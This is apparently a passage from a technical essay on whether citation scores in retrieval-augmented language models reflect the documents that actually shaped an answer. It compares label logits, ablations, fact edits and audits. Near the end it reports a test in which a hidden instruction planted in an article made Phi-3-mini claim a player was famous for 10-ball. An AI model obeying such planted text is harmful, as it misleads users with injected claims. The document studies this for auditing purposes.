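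A toy example with a two-entry hidden state shows how one logit can change without the other. Ignoring normalization, if the output vectors are (10, 0) for "1932" and (0, 2) for "AA", a hidden state of (2, 2) gives logits of 20 and 4. If the first entry comes from the model's memory and the second records that AA matches the answer, changing AA might lower the second entry to 1. The logit for "AA" would then fall to 2, while the logit for "1932" would stay at 20. Real output vectors overlap more, but a hidden state with 4,096 entries can easily hold both kinds of information.

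The label's logit also depends on the question, the answer so far and what the model learned in training. In the ranking experiments that inspired LoDIT, the model hadn't written an answer, so those results give at least as much reason to expect a high logit for any document that matches the question as for one the model used.

### A model that copies and a model that remembers

Suppose the prompt contains only AA (the history of the bridge) and CC (the ferry timetable). One model doesn't have the year the bridge opened in its weights, so it copies the year from AA. Another model has the year in its weights and produces it from there, but also detects that AA contains the same year. In both models, AA's label has a logit of 4 if AA contains the year the model is about to write and 2 if it doesn't. If AA isn't in the prompt, the logit is -2, LoDIT's target for unused labels.

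The table also includes a mixed model, which copies the year from AA, or recalls it from memory when AA is missing. Each cell gives the year the model writes and the logit of AA's label.

| | Copying model | Remembering model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA says 1932 | 1932, logit 4 | 1932, logit 4 | 1932, logit 4 |
| AA says 1957 | 1957, logit 4 | 1932, logit 2 | 1957, logit 4 |
| AA removed | a guess, logit -2 | 1932, logit -2 | 1932, logit -2 |

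With the original prompt, all three models write the same year and give AA the same logit. LoDIT would cite AA in every case, and the citation would be correct in the sense that AA supports the sentence. Changing AA is the only way to tell the copying model from the remembering one.

Editing the year distinguishes the mixed model from the remembering model, but deleting AA doesn't, because the mixed model can still produce the date from memory, just as it could from a second document with the same date. The mixed model is probably common, since Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the altered dates in the earlier experiment even when it could have produced the original ones from memory.

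A test of whether the answer depends on AA has to track how the edit changes the answer's probability. The change in the label's logit would be misleading, because the logit stays at 4 in the copying model, whose answer depends on AA, and falls to 2 in the remembering model, whose answer doesn't.

LoDIT's training doesn't favor copying over remembering in a case like this. If the annotator cited AA, all three models produce the right answer and the right logit for AA on the original prompt. The training data contain no altered copies of the documents that would distinguish the models.

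### Planting an answer in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization, in which a model attaches a citation to fit an answer it already has. They did this by copying phrases from answers into other documents. They used 1,444 questions that people had asked and that Wikipedia can answer, with five retrieved passages for each. Under its standard prompt, their model, Command R+, picks out the relevant documents, decides which to cite, writes the answer without citations, and then writes it again with them.

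The phrases were usually two to four tokens long, and the researchers added each one to the end of the other document. A phrase like "Emperor penguin" contains no facts about penguins, so they treated a citation of the altered document as a sign of post-rationalization.

| Altered document | Questions tested | Cited afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 702 | 57% |
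| Cited before for something else | 829 | 55% |

The percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of answers in which the phrase appeared again. If the remaining answers counted as not citing the altered document, the 57% would fall to between 36% and 40%.

Wallat and colleagues summarize this result as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful. The figure is the share of altered documents that were cited, in the condition where this happened most often, not the share of ordinary citations that misreport where an answer came from. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so some of these answers may have kept the original citation and added the new one.

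The test also can't show that the answer came from memory because, as in the Heath Ledger example, the model may have used the original document both times. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the extra text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and that checking this would require looking inside the model.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and suggest another explanation. The model might cite the altered document simply because the document now contains the phrase and the model was told to answer from the passages. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits. They also found that the phrase reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when it hadn't been planted, because the model tends to repeat itself. Its reappearance in Wallat and colleagues' test is therefore weak evidence that planting it had any effect.

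The two studies' results differ less for random documents than for relevant ones. After subtracting the citations that would have occurred anyway, Khan and Bhuyan found rates of 2% to 11% for random documents, compared with 12% in Wallat and colleagues' study. The much larger difference for relevant documents may arise because Command R+ chooses relevant documents before it writes, which could make it more likely to cite one that contains the right words.

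Khan and Bhuyan show how easily this kind of test can go wrong for documents already cited elsewhere in the answer. They selected documents that the original answer cited, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100%. With the planted words, the model cited the altered document somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, which would look like severe post-rationalization without that baseline. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, the rate rose by 11 to 20 percentage points.

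Together, these results show that citations often follow surface wording. Label logits could also rise when a document repeats the words of the answer, but neither study measured these logits.

### Answers from memory

Abbas and colleagues altered dates in the passages, which tests the answer instead of the citation. In one case, they changed the passages about the Seljuk Empire to give the date 1866. Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages. The year must have come from the model's memory, but the citations looked the same as any others.

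They think this difference partly explains why their rates are lower than those of Wallat and colleagues. Planting a phrase detects a citation that moves to a new document, while changing a value detects an answer that ignores the documents, so a model can fail one test and pass the other.

They also checked whether the probabilities in an ordinary run could reveal which answers came from memory. With the passages present, they measured the probability of the disputed value and how widely the model's probability was spread over other tokens. For all models except the smallest, which had only six answers from memory, both measures ranked a random pair of answers correctly 46% to 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When they removed the passages, the probability of the same value ranked pairs correctly 67% to 81% of the time.

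Their explanation is that once the supporting passage is in the prompt, a fact the model remembers looks the same as one it has just read. This is the first row of the bridge table, where the models are indistinguishable. Abbas and colleagues examined only the answer's own probabilities, so label logits may still carry some information about memory. They also point out that attention weights or hidden states might contain information that the output doesn't.

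LoDIT has no way to report that an answer came from the model's memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that an attribution method should assign such a statement to no source. Because LoDIT refuses to answer when no label passes its threshold, every answer a user sees has a citation.

### What happens inside a model when it cites

van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that determine whether it adds a citation. A typical prompt contained the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and asked for Uganda's capital. It told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. Just after the answer, they compared the logit of an opening bracket, which would start a citation, with the logit of a full stop. They measured how much of the difference between runs with relevant and irrelevant documents each swap of internal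 values restored or destroyed.

The model seems to start matching names in the first layer, where it processes "Uganda" in the document. Later layers carry the result to "Uganda" in the question. Although the question was worded the same in both runs, swapping the internal values at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation. Middle layers then add further checks. Disrupting a single attention head there could remove over 60% of the preference for citing, but no single head could restore more than about 30% of it. A citation therefore seems to need several conditions at once.

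They also multiplied the outputs of the components that favored citing by 1.2. This restored more than 90% of missing citations on these short questions, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. This result is the closest experimental evidence that a model's tendency to cite can change while its answer stays the same, as the toy hidden state suggests.

Citing and answering aren't completely separate, though. On 6,808 questions that required several documents, the same change raised the share answered with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to 2.4%, and the share answered correctly from 55% to 64%. At least some of the components seem to help with both. Van Dort and Heuss didn't map how the model produces its answers, so their suggestion that citing and answering run in parallel remains a hypothesis. They also studied written citations rather than label logits, for which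 LoDIT's training could create a different mechanism.

### Predicting an effect without being a cause

The best defense of LoDIT is that its scores can be useful without causing the answer. If documents with high label logits are reliably the ones whose removal makes the answer less likely, a system can use the logits to predict the effect of removal, even though they play no part in choosing the words.

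This reply is correct, and other methods already rely on it. RIFT, for example, uses a single unaltered run. Jin and colleagues specified their test of RIFT in advance and confirmed the result on held-out data. RIFT's correlation with the effects of replacing tokens is therefore evidence for the method, whatever one thinks of attention as an explanation.

No one has published this kind of evidence for LoDIT, and a good average result wouldn't be enough. For Qwen2.5-7B, about 8% of the claims that Abbas and colleagues could classify came from memory. A rule that always credited the documents would be right for about 92% of those claims but would miss every claim from memory. Label logits could be just as accurate overall and still not help a reader identify the claims from memory, where a warning is most needed.

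### Training the answer and the labels together

Another reply is that LoDIT trains the answer and the label logits at the same time, using the same weights, so the model might learn to use one computation for both. If some attention heads already copy "1932" from AA, the easiest way to raise AA's logit may be to reuse their output.

That could happen, but the training doesn't require it, since comparing the finished answer with each document would work just as well. Khan and Bhuyan's study gives a reason to be cautious about expecting unplanned benefits from training. They tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same base model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. None moved its citations to the planted text measurably less often than the base model, and one did so more often on questions about web pages (5.9% against 2.9%). Unlike those agents, LoDIT is trained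 on attribution, but it is trained to match annotators' citations.

LoDIT's refusals create a limited causal link between a document and the answer. Suppose the remembering model recalls 1932, and AA's label has a logit of 4 at every word. LoDIT shows the answer and cites AA. If AA instead gives 1957, the label's logit falls to 2, no document passes the threshold, and LoDIT shows a refusal. AA has therefore influenced whether the user sees the answer, even though the year came from memory. Training the model to refuse when the documents lack an answer could produce the same effect without the threshold. A simple removal test would correctly show that AA influenced the answer, but a reader would probably take this to mean that AA supplied the year.

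Training also changes the model that the logits are supposed to explain. With the same document labels, Llama 3.1's correctness score on QAMPARI's list questions rose from 2.24 before LoDIT's training to 31.73 afterwards. On ASQA it barely changed, from 61.61 to 61.52, and on ELI5 it fell from 30.36 to 27.98. This isn't a problem if the trained model writes the answers that users see, but its logits can't explain an answer from the original Llama model, even if both models produce the same sentence. An auditor who needs to explain a model already in use would have to run ablations on it or fit a score to its existing internal values.

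### Ablation has faults too

Defenders of label logits can also point out that ablation is an imperfect standard, because removing text can leave a prompt unlike anything in the model's training. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls the resulting distortions missingness bias. A classifier may give the wrong answer even when the remaining input contains everything it needs, which can make importance scores based on its predictions unreliable.

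*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a prompt that gave the size of a puzzle and the workers' speeds and asked how long the job would take. The model usually answered 1. Without the size and speeds, it had nothing to calculate and fell back on small, generic numbers: 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Only one of the five answers changed, whereas removing an instruction about units changed all five. Counting changed answers is misleading here because it makes the facts needed for the calculation seem much less important than the instruction, when the model's default guess just happened to match its original answer.

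Replacing a document with a placeholder, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention as an alternative to deletion, keeps the layout of the prompt, but the resulting prompt may also be unfamiliar to the model. Editing one fact keeps the prompt more natural but is easy to do badly. Abbas and colleagues at first changed dates in the text of passages but not in their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text, so a model that took 2016 from the title seemed to be using memory. Correcting this lowered the measured memory rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

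The edited value also has to be believable. When the passages gave 1967 as the year the first iPhone came out, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the date. Rejecting that date would have been reasonable, and wouldn't prove that the model had not used the passages when they gave the right one. Abbas and colleagues therefore suggest that their test measures resistance to contradictory evidence, and that small changes to a date come closest to measuring where an answer came from.

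Keeping the earlier part of the answer fixed can also hide a document's influence, as in the example of the birth year and the age. A label logit could capture this influence better, since training could lead the model to give the document's label a high logit throughout both sentences.

The ablation test can be repaired too. The AttriCoT method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) alters earlier parts of the answer as well as parts of the prompt, measures how each change affects the average log-probability of every later part, and fits a linear model to the results. This can show that the document affected the birth year and that the birth year affected the age, but it requires one forward pass for each altered version.

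*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) follows the same chain using scores from any existing attribution method. It discards negative scores, scales the rest so that each generated token's influences add up to 1, and passes influence back through the earlier tokens. Suppose the age gets 0.2 of its score directly from the document and 0.8 from the birth year, which in turn gets 0.9 from the document. The document's total influence on the age is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. Across several models and datasets, the method improved measured faithfulness by up to 40% on average. Because it discards negative scores, it can't show that a document made a statement less likely.

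These faults mean that the label logit isn't always wrong when it disagrees with an ablation score, but they don't make the logit evidence of influence. If AA has a high logit but removing it barely changes the probability of "1932", the model may not have used AA, or it may have copied the year from AA when it could also have produced it from memory. Changing the year in AA to 1935, in both the title and the text, would help to distinguish these cases.

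## Checking a fast score against ablations

LoDIT's developers didn't compare its label logits with the effects of removing documents, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can do so. Trying all 32 combinations of five short documents takes about 1.9 seconds by the earlier estimate, so a test on 400 questions would take about 13 minutes on one chip. The procedure works for any fast score:

1. Collect several hundred questions like those the system will receive. Let the model answer them with its usual prompt, and split the answers into sentences.
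2. Save each document's fast score for each sentence, using the run that produced the answer.
3. Remove documents and compute the probability of each original sentence again. With more than about five documents, use random removals instead of every combination.
4. Compare the scores with the effects of removal, and do the same for a trivial baseline, such as giving every document an equal score.
5. Repeat this for each type of question, such as single facts, lists, and questions that require several documents.

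The check should use the system's actual prompt, because small changes to it can matter. Abbas and colleagues found that the share of claims from memory rose from 5.4% to 12.6% when they put four worked examples in the prompt instead of none. Going from one retrieved passage to ten made no significant difference.

Sentences from the same answer aren't independent tests, since they share a question and a set of documents. Each question in Khan and Bhuyan's study gave up to seven claims, so they resampled whole questions to calculate their margins of error. With about 500 questions per dataset, they could reliably detect differences of about 7 percentage points between models, but not differences of 1 or 2.

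It also helps to decide in advance what would count as success. Jin and colleagues at first expected a score combining all the paths through the attention network to work best, but in exploratory tests the single strongest path did much better. Because they had chosen RIFT after seeing those results, they settled the terms of the next test before running it on new prompts. They fixed the code and the sample sizes, and required RIFT to beat three simple baselines on every dataset.

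### Two measures of agreement

The top-k log-probability drop measures how far the statement's log-probability falls when the k highest-scoring sources are missing:

drop(k) = log p(R | all sources) - log p(R | all sources except the top k)

In the bridge example, the label logits rank AA first, BB second and the ferry timetable CC last. Removing AA gives a drop of 0.1, and removing both AA and BB gives a drop of 3.0. A bad score that ranked CC first and BB second would give drops of 0 and 0.1. The two scores are hard to tell apart at k = 1 but easy at k = 2, so it is worth trying several values of k. At k = 3 all three sources are gone, so every score gives a drop of 3.0.

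The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole set of scores. For each of many random subsets of the sources, the sum of the subset's scores is the predicted effect of keeping only those sources. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the statement's actual probabilities given each subset, so it is 1 if the two orders match and -1 if they are reversed.

There are only eight ways to select from three documents, so the bridge example can include every selection. The mean label logits are 3.725 for AA, 3.225 for BB and 2.05 for CC. Rank 1 is the lowest, and tied selections share the average of their ranks.

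| Documents kept | Sum of logits | Rank by logits | Rank by equal scores | Actual log-probability | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | -3.2 | 1.5 |
| CC | 2.05 | 2 | 3 | -3.2 | 1.5 |
| BB | 3.225 | 3 | 3 | -0.3 | 4.5 |
| AA | 3.725 | 4 | 3 | -0.3 | 4.5 |
| BB, CC | 5.275 | 5 | 6 | -0.3 | 4.5 |
| AA, CC | 5.775 | 6 | 6 | -0.3 | 4.5 |
| AA, BB | 6.95 | 7 | 6 | -0.2 | 7.5 |
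| AA, BB, CC | 9.0 | 8 | 8 | -0.2 | 7.5 |

The correlation of 0.93 between the label logits' ranks and the actual ranks is less impressive than it looks, because equal scores for all three documents get 0.81. Even swapping the scores of AA and CC, which would put the ferry timetable first, would give 0.62.

Positive scores always have a larger sum when more documents remain, which also helped the random scores in the image test. The advantage is large here because the full and empty prompts make up a quarter of the cases. It shrinks as the number of sources grows. If only two of 98 sentences matter, giving every sentence the same score would produce an LDS of roughly 0.1.

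With few documents, a stricter test is to compare only selections of the same size. The label logits have a correlation of 0.87 among the three pairs, and the scores with AA and CC swapped have -0.87. Single documents give the same results. If every document has the same score, the scores can't rank selections of the same size.

The LDS also doesn't measure the size of the effects. In the bridge example, the leave-one-out scores (0.1, 0.1 and 0) and the Shapley values (1.5, 1.5 and 0) both get a perfect 1, although they give very different impressions of how much AA matters.

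An average can hide large differences between statements. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show ContextCite's predictions for 16 randomly chosen statements from answers to Google search queries, and the rank correlations range from 0.37 to 0.96. The statement with the lowest correlation had log-odds that varied by only about 3 across the removals, while the log-odds of many others varied by 40 or more. When the documents hardly affect a statement, there is little to rank, so it is best to report such statements separately.

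Both measures need the probability of a fixed text. For models that don't provide it, Pan and colleagues use a third measure, which compares the meaning of the original answer with that of a new answer written without the top-ranked sources.

### Scores that keep more words

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a related flaw in two existing measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Both blank out words with probabilities that depend on the attribution scores. Soft-NS keeps a word with a score of 0.9 in the prompt with 90% probability, and rates the attribution as good if the model's predictions stay close to the original ones. Soft-NC removes the same word with 90% probability, and rates the attribution as good if the predictions change a lot.

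Soft-NS is flawed because a method can do well on it by giving every word a high score. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for three words keep 2.4 of them on average, while scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 keep 0.6, even though the ranking is the same. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a Soft-NS of 0.132, while four gradient-based methods kept about 20 and got about 0.087.

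Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a target π. For a target of 0.5, the power is about 3.3 for the high scores in the example and 0.42 for the low ones. The chances of keeping the three words become 0.71, 0.48 and 0.31 for the method with high scores and 0.61, 0.51 and 0.38 for the method with low scores, so both keep 1.5 words on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

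After the correction, random scores had the lowest average Soft-NS on both models tested (7 and 8 billion parameters), at 0.427 and 0.365. The best methods scored 0.505 and 0.467. On the corrected Soft-NC, random scores still beat at least two of the eight real methods on each model. Most methods did better than random only when π was above 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order or whether the model simply needs more context to do the task. Blanking out words also produces unnatural input, and the correction doesn't change that.

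These measures would require rescaling label logits to between 0 and 1, and without the correction, the choice of scale could determine the result. The top-k drop avoids this problem because every method removes the same number of sources, though removing a long document still removes more text than removing a short one.

### Finding a needle

Another kind of test uses prompts in which the right attribution is known in advance. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence giving the password to "the zone of Hagazin" in a long, irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they calculated the hit ratio, the share of a method's total score that falls on the hidden sentence, the question and the general instructions.

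They tested six methods at several prompt lengths, placing the sentence at different depths. Here are some of the hit ratios, in percent:

| | Llama 2 7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama 2 7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.50 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Gradient length | 11.49 | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| Gradient times input | 12.20 | 1.68 | 1.81 |
| TDD (token distributions) | 15.57 | 3.37 | 4.39 |
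| TokenSHAP (Shapley values) | 17.73 | 5.24 | 3.73 |
| AtMan (suppressed attention) | 19.94 | 4.34 | 3.12 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 6.62 | 5.59 |

At 10,000 tokens, every method put over 90% of its score on irrelevant text. This doesn't quite show that the methods collapse in long prompts, as the researchers conclude, because the hit ratio (the share of the score on relevant text) can be low even if each of the thousands of irrelevant tokens has a tiny score. With Mistral, AT2's hit ratio fell from 20.43% at 1,000 tokens to 5.59% at 10,000, but the average relevant token went from about 3 times the score of the average irrelevant token to about 8 times. By that measure, AT2 separated relevant from irrelevant tokens better in the longer prompt.

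AT2 also looks better in the researchers' own pruning test. When they deleted the half of the tokens that AT2 scored lowest, Qwen3-14B still answered 81.2% of a set of questions correctly, compared with 82.1% when they deleted only a tenth. With equal scores for all tokens, deleting half reduced accuracy to 45.5%. AT2 was weaker under heavier pruning. With 95% of the tokens deleted, accuracy was 36.2% with AT2 and 51.2% with the researchers' own method. That method also had the best hit ratios, between 15% and 45%, but it has to run an optimization for every answer, so it isn't a fast score.

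A version of the test for document labels would plant an invented fact in one of five documents and count how often that document's label ranks first. Random guessing would rank it first 20% of the time. The question and instructions have no labels, so a method couldn't improve its result by assigning score to them, as it can in the original test. Because the fact is invented, the model also couldn't answer from memory. But the test is easy because only one document contains the answer. A score that passes it may still fail when two documents contain the same date.

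### Changing a fact instead of deleting it

One can test the bridge answer by replacing 1932 with 1947 in AA alone, then in BB alone, then in both, including any titles, and recording the probabilities of both years after "It opened in" each time. If 1947 overtakes 1932 when both documents change, the model follows the documents. If changing AA alone is enough for this, the model follows AA over BB when the two conflict, although it may have used both when they agreed. The fall in the probability of "1932" after each edit can replace the leave-one-out score in the comparison with the label logits.

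In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) say that a good replacement must change the meaning, keep the same type and form of expression, and remain plausible in context (for example, "two thirds" of schools instead of "three quarters"). They used such edits to detect whether a meeting summary leaves out a fact. If the summary contains the fact, replacing it in the source should make the summary less likely.

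Their test had 80 pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without, and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The measure was the chance of ranking a random summary of each type correctly, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Change to the source | Result across the four models |
|---|---|
| Replace the fact | 0.71 to 0.78 |
| Average of up to three replacements | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Delete the fact | 0.73 to 0.79 |
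| Use another item's replacement | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| Delete unrelated text | 0.49 to 0.53 |
| Replace the fact, minus the effect of rewording it | 0.59 to 0.62 |

The controls with mismatched replacements and unrelated deletions show that the effect depends on the right fact. In the last row, however, rewording a fact without changing its meaning also made the summaries less likely, and subtracting that effect removed much of the method's success. A test on the bridge documents should therefore include a harmless edit, such as "opened in 1932" to "was opened in 1932", and a change to an unrelated fact in AA.

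Deletion worked about as well as replacement here, whereas in experiments by Abbas and colleagues, deletion-based scores did poorly at separating memory from context. Deletion probably worked here because a model can't have memorized the details of a private meeting, so deleting them leaves it with few other ways to produce the same words. Replacement is more useful when the model may have memorized the answer.

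#### Facts the model knows

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, provide a convenient design for such cases. They started with 155 well-known facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and wrote short documents of equal length for each one. With the question "What is the capital of France?", a fast score can be tested like this:

| Document | Expected answer | What a measure of influence should give |
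|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Unclear: either source is possible |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | A high score |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | A low score |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | A low score |

The Tokyo document is the most useful one because the model would be very unlikely to give that answer without it. A label logit that is high for the Paris and Tokyo documents and low for the other two might reflect influence, but it might equally reflect agreement with the answer. Adding cases where the model still answers "Paris" despite the Tokyo document, or where it misreads a document, would help distinguish the two.

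Afendulev and colleagues used the design to study models' reports of whether an answer came from the document or from their training. Models with 7 to 32 billion parameters attributed the answer to the document in the Paris and Tokyo cases and to their training in the other two. Swapping the document after the answer never changed the report, so the models weren't simply rereading it. But the report may reflect that a relevant document was available, whether or not the model used it, so asking the model doesn't replace the test.

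An evaluation should separate results for facts the model knows from results for facts it doesn't. In Abbas and colleagues' study of Qwen2.5-7B, 13.2% of claims came from memory when the model could produce the value without documents, and 2.9% when it couldn't. Their main detection signal ranked 78% of random pairs correctly overall, but only 65% among the facts the model knew, where detection matters most.

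### Scoring everything and checking a few

A system that can't ablate every document can use the fast score to choose which ones to remove. Liu and colleagues do this in AttriBoT with a small model, but label logits could screen the documents without any extra passes.

Suppose a question comes with ten documents of 150 tokens each, and the model has 8 billion parameters. On the same chip as before, the options after the answer is finished are:

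| Check | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Label logits only | 0 | almost none |
| Remove each of the top two | 2 | 0.4 s |
| Also remove both together | 3 | 0.6 s |
| Remove each of the ten | 10 | 2.2 s |
| 32 random removals | 32 | 3.8 s |
| Every combination | 1,024 | 2 min |

Removing both together is worth the extra 0.2 seconds, in case they contain the same fact, as AA and BB do.

The top two documents aren't always the best ones to check. If AA's label is far above the citation threshold and BB's is just below it, as in the four-word bridge answer, checking BB is more likely to change the citations than checking AA. For a system that cites only one document, checking the top-ranked one makes more sense.

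#### Documents the screen misses

This approach can miss the document an answer came from because it never removes a document with a low fast score. Suppose the model misreads a construction date in document HH as the opening date. HH doesn't support the answer, so its label may rank near the bottom. The system would remove two other documents, see no change in the answer, and might conclude that the year came from the model's memory.

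One more pass with all ten documents removed can catch this, and it takes only about 0.02 seconds because just the question and answer remain. If removing all ten lowers the log-probability by 3.0 while removing the top two lowers it by 0.1, the unchecked documents matter. Either the screen missed one, or they contain other copies of the same fact. The system can then remove the remaining eight one at a time, or mark the attribution as incomplete.

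A random audit estimates how often the screen misses a document that matters. The auditor takes a random sample of answers, removes each document in turn, whatever its score, and counts the answers in which a low-ranked document turns out to matter, for example because removing it halves the statement's probability. Auditing 100 answers with ten documents each would take under four minutes. If the screen missed such a document in 5% of answers, the sample would almost certainly include at least one miss. If the sample included none, the true rate would probably be below 3%. The sample has to be random because auditing only the answers that users complain about would reveal little about the rest.

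Audits can also help correct the scores. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, did this for the internal components of language models, such as single neurons. They estimated every component's effect from gradients, with little computation, and then made 256 exact measurements per layer. They used some of these on the largest estimates and the rest on a sample spread across large and small ones, then shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than checking only the largest estimates, in the same time.

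The correction works because many components' errors have the same sign. Ten documents are too few to estimate a shift for one answer, but errors may recur across answers. For example, if audits show that the label logits are regularly too low for the last document in the prompt, the system can raise that document's score or check it more often. Any comparison with other methods should give each method the same total number of model runs, as Pan and colleagues do, and should count the audit runs toward that total.

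### Readers and auditors

A reader who wants to know when the bridge opened can use either AA or BB, but an auditor who asks why the model wrote 1932 needs to know which of them influenced the answer. The same fast score can be good enough for the reader and useless to the auditor. Human judgments of support can test the score for the reader's purpose, but testing it for the auditor's requires removing and editing the sources.

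In one of ContextCite's examples, a sentence supports an answer but has little effect on it. Llama-3-8B correctly answered that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party. The highest-scoring sentence in the article it was given calls Askin the first Liberal premier of New South Wales, which directly supports the answer. But its score was 0.04, compared with 34.3 for the top sentence in an example about a news article. The low score indicates that removing the sentence would have changed almost nothing, either because the rest of the article also links Askin to the Liberals or because the model had already learned his party in training.

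Measures of influence can still help readers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to judge whether its own answers were correct, showing it either the whole context or only the sources that ContextCite ranked highest. Showing only those sources improved its judgments by up to about 5% on two sets of questions. If the text that led to a statement doesn't support it, the statement is more likely to be wrong.

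A system might also warn readers when an answer seems to come from memory. Abbas and colleagues calculated when such warnings are worthwhile. If missing a memory-based claim is c times as bad as a false alarm, more than 1/(1 + c) of the warnings must be right. If the two errors are equally bad, more than half must be right, and their best detector reached only 45%. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%.

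For an auditor, checking a short list of top-ranked sources is safer than checking only the first. In another of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, an article about the player Yukio Akakariyama contained a hidden instruction to mention 10-ball, a form of pool. Phi-3-mini wrote that Akakariyama was famous for 10-ball. Most of the answer still came from the real article, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction among the top three sources but not first. A reader looking for support for the 10-ball claim would have found none and could have stopped there, but an auditor tracing where the claim came from would have had to check all three.
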